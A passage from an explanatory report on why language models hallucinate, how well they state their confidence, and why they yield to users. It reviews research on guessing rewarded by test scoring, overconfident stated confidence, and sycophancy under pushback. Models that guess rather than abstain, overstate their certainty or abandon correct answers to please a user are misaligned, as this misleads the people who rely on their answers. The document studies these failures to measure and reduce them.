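Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of the model's statements that are false is at least twice the judge's error rate, apart from small corrections like those above. In the birthday example, half of the test statements are true, and a fifth of those concern people the model has never seen, so these make up 10% of the test. The judge cannot tell them from statements with the wrong date and rejects them, which gives it an error rate of 10%. Doubling that gives 20% again.

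This lets researchers apply what they know about mistakes in sorting tasks to mistakes in writing. Models get birthdays wrong because there is no pattern to learn. Large models seldom misspell words, since spelling does have patterns. Other errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that settles it comes earlier in the sentence. If the two endings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. False statements in the training text also cause errors, since models can repeat them.

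A developer cannot solve the problem by adding many examples of people saying "I don't know" to the training text, because the theorem's bound holds even with such examples included. When a writer admits not knowing somebody's birthday, the model can learn little from that about the gaps in its own data.

### The bound applies to base models that answer

Kalai and Vempala explicitly tell readers not to take their paper's title as a claim that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper gives a counterexample. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly, so pretraining would never produce it. Post-training can move a model closer to such a program because it no longer aims only to match the training text. In OpenAI's own measurements on a multiple-choice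 exam, which both papers reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less well calibrated after it.

Losing calibration does not make a model truthful, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that is not in its training data. They prove three things:

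- A calibrated model whose data lack enough facts must innovate.
- A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.
- A model that hallucinates must be innovating, since the setting assumes training data without errors.

Das and Srivastava also conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, their guaranteed minimum shrinks as the collection of text grows and eventually disappears. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption to prevent this, but Das and Srivastava do not.

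Their setting leaves out reasoning, because it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A real model that has read a shop's opening hours and a list of public holidays can write a correct new sentence about whether the shop is open on Easter Monday. Buyers also want new sentences, since a model that only repeated its training text could not summarise yesterday's meeting. The narrower practical lesson is that a model is at risk of inventing an answer when asked for an arbitrary fact it has no source for. The remedies are to give it a source or have it decline to answer.

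### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it would do so further if developers scored models differently. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about a person's birthday can still expect 1/365 of a point if it guesses a date. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

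In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with invented facts.

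Some school exams solved this problem long ago by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a company wants answers only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Call this threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.)

To see why the rule works, let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. The expected score for answering is

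*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *p* > *t*.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, reports results that show how much the rule matters. They come from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows both models rescored, in points per 100 questions.

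| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% confidence | 22 | 24 |
| 1 point | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 points | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 points | 90% | −212 | −651 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini wins by two points. It falls behind once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one, and in almost all business uses errors do more harm than that. At any penalty of one point or more, both models score worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question.

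The Nature paper repeats the comparison with and without an instruction telling both models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy than o4-mini, 16.0% against 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and reached 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from caution, not from knowing less. The instruction also raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%.

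None of this measures how much hallucination the tests cause. OpenAI says in its summary that evaluations do not cause it directly. The argument is that they contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on test scores. This is plausible, but the papers do not test it by training models under different scoring rules. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, and blaming the whole industry's leaderboards is convenient for a developer. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own post-training however the leaderboards score them.

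### How many errors can a simple check remove?

Kalai and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they disagree. The researchers tested this on SimpleQA with four of the leading models in February 2026. The table gives results per 100 questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the paper's scores.

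| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 28, then 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 44, then 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 47, then 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 30, then 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Some of the remaining errors are cases where the model made the same mistake twice, which the check cannot catch. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, so it costs more.

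In a second round, the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question. The check now improved every model's score. The improvement is less impressive for questions with no penalty for wrong answers, because there the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Telling the models the penalty also helped without any check. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A company that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a product's standing instructions should expect fewer guesses, but not 90% accuracy.

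### What a "hallucination rate" measures

SimpleQA dates from 2024, and models have improved since. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes more recent results from its own benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and business. The benchmark's main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%.

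The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which means wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together. Right answers do not count at all. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. To find the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, a buyer also needs the accuracy:

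wrong answers per 100 = hallucination rate × (100 − right answers per 100).

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The 12-point difference means that about 12 of every 100 answers were wrong. The other 9 were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 that were not fully right, is therefore about 57%. The model still gave more than six right answers for each wrong one, but a manager who saw only the 57% could conclude that it is wrong more often than right.

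The opposite mistake is to read a hallucination rate as a share of all questions, which makes a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's new model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis similarly lists Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting with the lowest rate, 4%. But the rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Voss adds that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, Carbon failed to give a right answer on at most 55 of every 100 questions and gave a wrong one on 4.2% of those, or at most two or three per 100 questions overall.

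A low rate also doesn't show that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B is in third place, with 8%, though its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion adjustable connections, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's summary explains how a small model can do well on such a measure. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

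### Large differences between leading models

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it that November, the best models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The highest accuracy is now 79%, and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%. Version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

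The gains are unlikely to come from models memorising test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

The leading models still behave very differently when they do not know something. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon, at its high reasoning setting, first on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads, but its hallucination rate at its highest setting is roughly 57%, compared with about 4% for Carbon at its medium setting. Missing data can hardly explain so large a gap, because developers train on much of the same web text. Differences in post-training are a more likely explanation, and if so, many of the wrong answers come from a choice the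 developer could change.

A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's Argon model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities, partly because it hallucinated less. Argon's hallucination rate on the current version of the benchmark is also 4%. So a developer can sharply reduce wrong guesses and still produce one of the leading models.

The better model to buy depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable has the higher net score. If each loses nine points, Fable would score 79 − 108, or −29, while Carbon would score at least 24, if Voss is right that it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The one-point penalty might suit a brainstorming tool, and the nine-point penalty a service that tells callers which of their medicines they can safely combine. Both models might answer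 differently if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so a buyer would have to test that.

Google also limited Carbon to selected users at launch, so its low rate on the leaderboard was no use to companies that could not yet buy it.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall. Many products also use retrieval, in which the software searches the web or a company's files and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This directly helps with one-off facts, such as a supplier's delivery date that appears only in a single email no developer trained on. When the email is in the input, the model does not have to remember or guess the date.

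Retrieval also helps with facts that the training text did contain. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database of publications built only from the training text would still be useful, because it would store titles exactly, unlike a neural network.

Search lets a model answer more questions correctly, but OpenAI's summary says that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size and search tools, because some real questions are unanswerable. For example, a private person's birthday may not appear in any document. When a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or say it doesn't know, and a model that learned to guess in training may well guess.

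The search can also find the wrong document. An outdated price list may match a customer's question as closely as the current one does, and a model that copies the old price accurately still gives a wrong answer. The company has to remove old files from the collection or clearly label them as outdated, because retraining the model would not help much.

Finally, a model can misreport a document it has been given. Researchers call this closed-domain hallucination, because the input contains the source needed to check the answer. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why it must happen. Anyone who can compare the answer with the source can filter out the errors, which is not possible for a birthday that appears nowhere. Still, Voss cites hallucination rates of 3.3% to 7% for three models on a document summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Summarising is one of the easier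 tasks, since the model needs only the text it is given.

Answers that link to sources still need checking. Voss also describes an October 2026 study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, which found that on the three lowest-ranked AI platforms the citations were wrong more often than the answers. A reader who sees a link but doesn't open it may trust such an answer too much. Specialist legal research tools have the same problem, and the stakes are higher.

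Some newer tests account for this. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Models produce complete pieces of legal work, and the test checks each piece against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A buyer who plans to use a model with documents will learn more from this kind of test than from a test of recall.

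### Which sources does hallucination come from?

Hallucinations fall into all five rows of the classification, and how long they are likely to last differs greatly from row to row. No published figure gives each row's share. The gap between Carbon and Fable suggests that training choices account for many of the wrong answers that leading models still give from memory. Models will continue to lack some facts, because new one-off facts appear every day, but a missing fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway.

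| Source | Its part in hallucination | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical limit | Questions that no program can always answer correctly, as in the diagonal proof. Ordinary factual questions are seldom of this kind | Nothing, except abstention or a narrower task |
| Statistical limit | Facts that the training text gives once or not at all | A document that contains the fact. Where none exists, the model can only abstain |
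| Architectural limit | Facts that the text repeats but the network stores badly, such as some book and article titles. Limited size and imperfect training may also contribute | A database or search tool, and perhaps a larger or better-trained network |
| Training choice | Guessing where the model could abstain, and repeating falsehoods from the training text | Post-training that penalises wrong answers more than abstention, and better data |
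| Product choice | Search switched off, outdated files, no comparison of answers with their sources, or instructions that encourage guessing | The vendor or the customer, usually without retraining, at the price of slower or fewer answers |

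## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Abstention removes wrong answers only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A company that wants its chatbot to pass doubtful cases to staff needs a way to find them, and the simplest is to have the model give a confidence score with each answer. These scores help only if the model has good confidence calibration, meaning that the scores closely match how often its answers are right.

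### From stated confidence to a calibration error

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. To check this, a tester needs only two things for each answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*: a confidence figure and a judgement of whether the answer was right. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. For 100 answers from a customer-service chatbot, the result might look like this:

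| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.13. The result depends somewhat on how wide the tester makes the groups, so small differences between studies mean little.

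The Brier score is calculated without grouping answers. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 regardless of its accuracy.

A model can have a calibration error of zero and still not help staff decide which answers to check. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives 60 answers 90% confidence, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 answers 40% confidence, and 16 of those are right. Both models have a calibration error of zero, because the confidence they give matches the share of answers that are right. If staff have time to check 40 answers, they can check model B's less confident ones and find 24 of its 30 errors. With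 model A they have to pick at random, and will find about 12.

The Brier score does distinguish the two models, at 0.21 for A and 0.15 for B. So does a ranking score called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A scores 50%, the same as chance, and model B scores about 79%.

### What post-training did to GPT-4

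The confidence a model states is separate from the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which concerns the hidden probabilities the network assigns to text. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can be well calibrated in either sense and badly calibrated in the other.

Researchers can check a model's hidden probabilities with multiple-choice questions, because the probability of the token "B" serves as the model's confidence that B is the answer. In OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4, published in 2023, the base model had a calibration error of 0.007, less than one percentage point. Post-training raised the error about tenfold, to 0.074.

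*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models answered in their own words. The researchers asked a model each question many times, counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion connections, this confidence reliably matched how often the answers were right in base models that replied in a word or a sentence, but not in post-trained models.

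One explanation for the base models' good results is that pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. Pretraining tends to find such simple improvements, but post-training has other goals and may undo them.

Base models, which have had no post-training, also lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, so post-training isn't the only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach. A model often can't predict this when it still has to work through the problem.

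Researchers can recover some of the calibration that models lose in post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Google's small base model Gemma-3-12B to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reduced the calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07.

### Rewarding right answers alone breeds overconfidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that developers usually train reasoning models with the same all-or-nothing scoring that most tests use, which encourages guessing. If the model also states its confidence, that statement has no effect on the reward, so the training does nothing to make it accurate. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but it would not teach the model to state its confidence accurately.

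Damani and colleagues instead subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the reward for a given answer is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gains by finding the best answer it can. Rewarding the Brier score alone would not encourage good answers, because a model could get the maximum score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

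The researchers tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
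|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the ordinary reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% on HotpotQA and the other tests, as one would expect from a model that reports complete confidence in almost every answer. That model's ranking score was 50%, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

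The base model also stated its confidence badly, with an error of 0.53, even though Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, including some from the Qwen family, are well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by repeated sampling. This base model had little ability to report its confidence accurately even before ordinary post-training, so post-training did not create the problem. A developer who wants a model to have this ability has to train for it.

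Prompting reduced the error much less than training did. When the researchers told the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A company that buys a badly calibrated model probably can't fix its calibration with standing instructions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on mathematics problems. The Brier penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Another variant first studied 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model. Outside mathematics, it had the lowest calibration error of all, at 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training stage made the model forget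 other things.

Later researchers have kept the basic idea but changed the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier penalty with a reward based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. That experiment also used a model with 7 billion connections, so it is still unclear how large the gains would be in a leading commercial product.

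### How well do leading models state their confidence?

Vendors rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results for dozens of tests on every model but no calibration results. The available measurements come mostly from outside researchers and tend to cover models one or two versions older than those on sale.

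The most favourable results come from a multiple-choice test. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions. Some required mathematics or imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing would have. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. A good result for a vendor's large model therefore doesn't show that its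 cheaper model will also do well.

These results may overstate the models' ability, since it is easy to see that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable. Questions that a model can answer wrongly from a document are a harder test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers with 90% to 100% confidence, so a rule such as "send anything below 90% to a person" would have caught very few errors. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, and slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

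The difference between those two models is another sign that the developer's choices matter. It also suggests that a model can be useful without often declining to answer. If Fable 5.2 states its confidence as accurately as Fable 5 did, a customer could choose its own confidence threshold and discard the answers that fall below it.

AI agents have to judge whether they can finish a whole task, and they do this less well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that every tested model was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. Reasoning models did no better than others. The models made roughly sensible decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their own estimates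 of success, so their poor decisions came from wrong estimates. Showing a model its earlier failures helped only in some cases.

The gap can be much wider on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it rated its chance of success at 50% or higher. They removed flawed or already solved items, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It settled nine (10.3%), about 51 percentage points below its average estimate.

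Part of that gap comes from the selection, because a model that picks the most promising problems from a large set will tend to pick those whose chances it has overestimated. The researchers also did not give each problem a fixed amount of computing, so more effort might have produced more solutions. Even so, the estimates were useful for deciding where to start. The model solved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, and only 2 of the 42 it had rated between 50% and 59%. Its ranking score was 71%. A manager could reasonably use such figures to decide which tasks to try first, but not to promise a client how many will succeed.

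### Asking a chatbot about its own limits

Many people simply ask the chatbot what it is good at. An experiment from December 2026 gives a reason to distrust the answer. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI which model they were, without the standing instructions that a product normally supplies. Their answers gave the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not correctly identify the version or whether it was the large or the small model in the range.

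Variengien also asked them to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, and Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, gave similar estimates. Access to the web and coding tools, which the models could have used to test themselves, barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out where its training data ended and inferred that it must be a later release.

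Variengien calls these quick results, but the proposed explanation is plausible. The text a model learns from in pretraining describes older models, because people wrote it before the new one existed. The model may therefore describe itself largely from what people wrote about its predecessors. This would also explain how models can underestimate their general ability and still be too sure of particular answers, since neither estimate would be based on a record of their own results.

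Other models get even their maker wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which said in Chinese that it was ChatGPT and then that it was developed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The vendor can fix this in a finished product by putting the model's name and version in its standing instructions. The chatbot will then identify itself correctly, but its description of what it can do may be no more accurate.

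Researchers have not settled whether models can examine their own internal workings. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge, though outsiders cannot directly examine the most promising models. Buyers can test a model's claims about its abilities without waiting for an answer. If a chatbot says that it reads scanned invoices reliably, or that it can't read them at all, giving it 50 scanned invoices will provide much better evidence than its statement.

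### How much of the problem can training remove?

On questions like those in its training, much of the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy results from how developers choose to train it. Damani and colleagues removed nearly all of it by changing the training reward and having the model analyse its uncertainty, while keeping the same network and questions. On unfamiliar tests, their best-known method still left a calibration error of 0.21, seven times the error on HotpotQA, a test with questions like those in training. The model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers to the same question that could not all be right.

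Training on more subjects should reduce that remainder, but a developer can't train a model on every customer's questions in advance. Developers use answers that someone has marked to train a model to estimate how likely it is to be right. No marked answers exist yet for a new product line or a change in the law, so the training data don't determine how often the model will be right. This part of the problem is a statistical limit and is likely to last.

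The customer can supply some of the missing marks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested this on GPT-5-mini, which had a calibration error of 0.624 when it rated the emotional tone of texts. The researchers used examples they had already marked to fit a simple curve that converts stated confidence into the share of right answers, which reduced the error to 0.005. In the customer-service example above, the same kind of correction would change a stated confidence of 95% to 80%.

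The improvement may be less useful than it looks. The corrected Brier score was 0.130, close to what a model would get by stating 15% confidence for every answer and being right 15% of the time. If that is roughly what happened, the correction brought the model's stated confidence into line with its overall accuracy, but that confidence still can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, as with model A's constant 70%. Besides the calibration error, a buyer should therefore ask for the ranking score, or at least the share of right answers at high and low confidence.

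A correction can also stop working. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields and that a vendor's update can change it. A company that relies on a confidence threshold has to grade the model's answers on a new sample of its own cases after each update. The paper also warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average. An employee who sees "93%" beside an answer may skip a check that a vaguer warning would have prompted.

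## Why do models agree with users, and who could change it?

A well-calibrated answer is of little use if the model drops it as soon as the user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. Suppose a finance manager asks a chatbot whether a payment counts as this year's revenue, gets the right answer, and replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Many models will then apologise and give the wrong answer, although the manager has offered no new information.

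### Three behaviours with one name

Researchers use the word for at least three behaviours:

- giving up a correct answer under pressure, as in the revenue example
- praising what the user favours, such as a weak business plan
- endorsing the user's conduct, for example by telling someone who left rubbish in a park that they did nothing wrong

A model that often shows one kind of sycophancy may rarely show another. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point to two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models keep correct answers, and the least on ELEPHANT, which tests how they respond to people's accounts of personal conflicts.

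How often a model changes its answer depends partly on how the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked commercial models for verdicts on short moral stories and then challenged the verdicts. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite view, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pressure. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without giving another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's single "sycophancy score" unless the vendor also explains what the user in the test did.

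### How ratings can reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known explanation. It found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to the ratings used in post-training. In a common version of that training, a model writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. A second network, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

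A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may prefer a reply that agrees over one that correctly names Canberra. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models, which are trained to predict people's choices, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. An assistant trained on such choices can raise its score by agreeing with users.

This became the standard account, but few researchers checked whether models were already sycophantic before anyone rated their replies, even though Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions. They also found that training on ratings neither increased nor removed this tendency.

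### Where in training does sycophancy begin?

In post-training, worked examples usually come before preference training, which uses ratings or pairs of better and worse replies. Any tasks with checkable answers tend to come last. If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should be low until preference training and then jump. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested for that jump in open models whose developers had released copies saved at different stages.

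*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on three model families. In the pushback test, users disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. In the opinion test, a user described their background and beliefs and asked which side of an argument the model supported, so a score of 50% would be neutral. The conduct test used ELEPHANT. The table shows the percentage of each model's replies that were sycophantic.

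| Test | Model | Base model | After worked examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
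| Conduct | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Conduct | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Conduct | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came after preference training, when the developer trained the model on tasks with checkable answers.

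The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Worked examples and preference data produced it about equally strongly, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many worked examples.

The title still overstates the case. In all three families, the preferred replies in the preference data showed the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, as Sharma and colleagues would predict. Other AI models that had themselves been through preference training also wrote many of the worked examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human raters' taste for agreement could have entered the data this way.

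Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different things. The team gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved copies from five model families. In some tests the question came with a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and in others the user objected after the model had answered.

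Every base model already gave weight to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this order. This order makes sense if the models learned it from ordinary text, where experts are presumably right more often than strangers.

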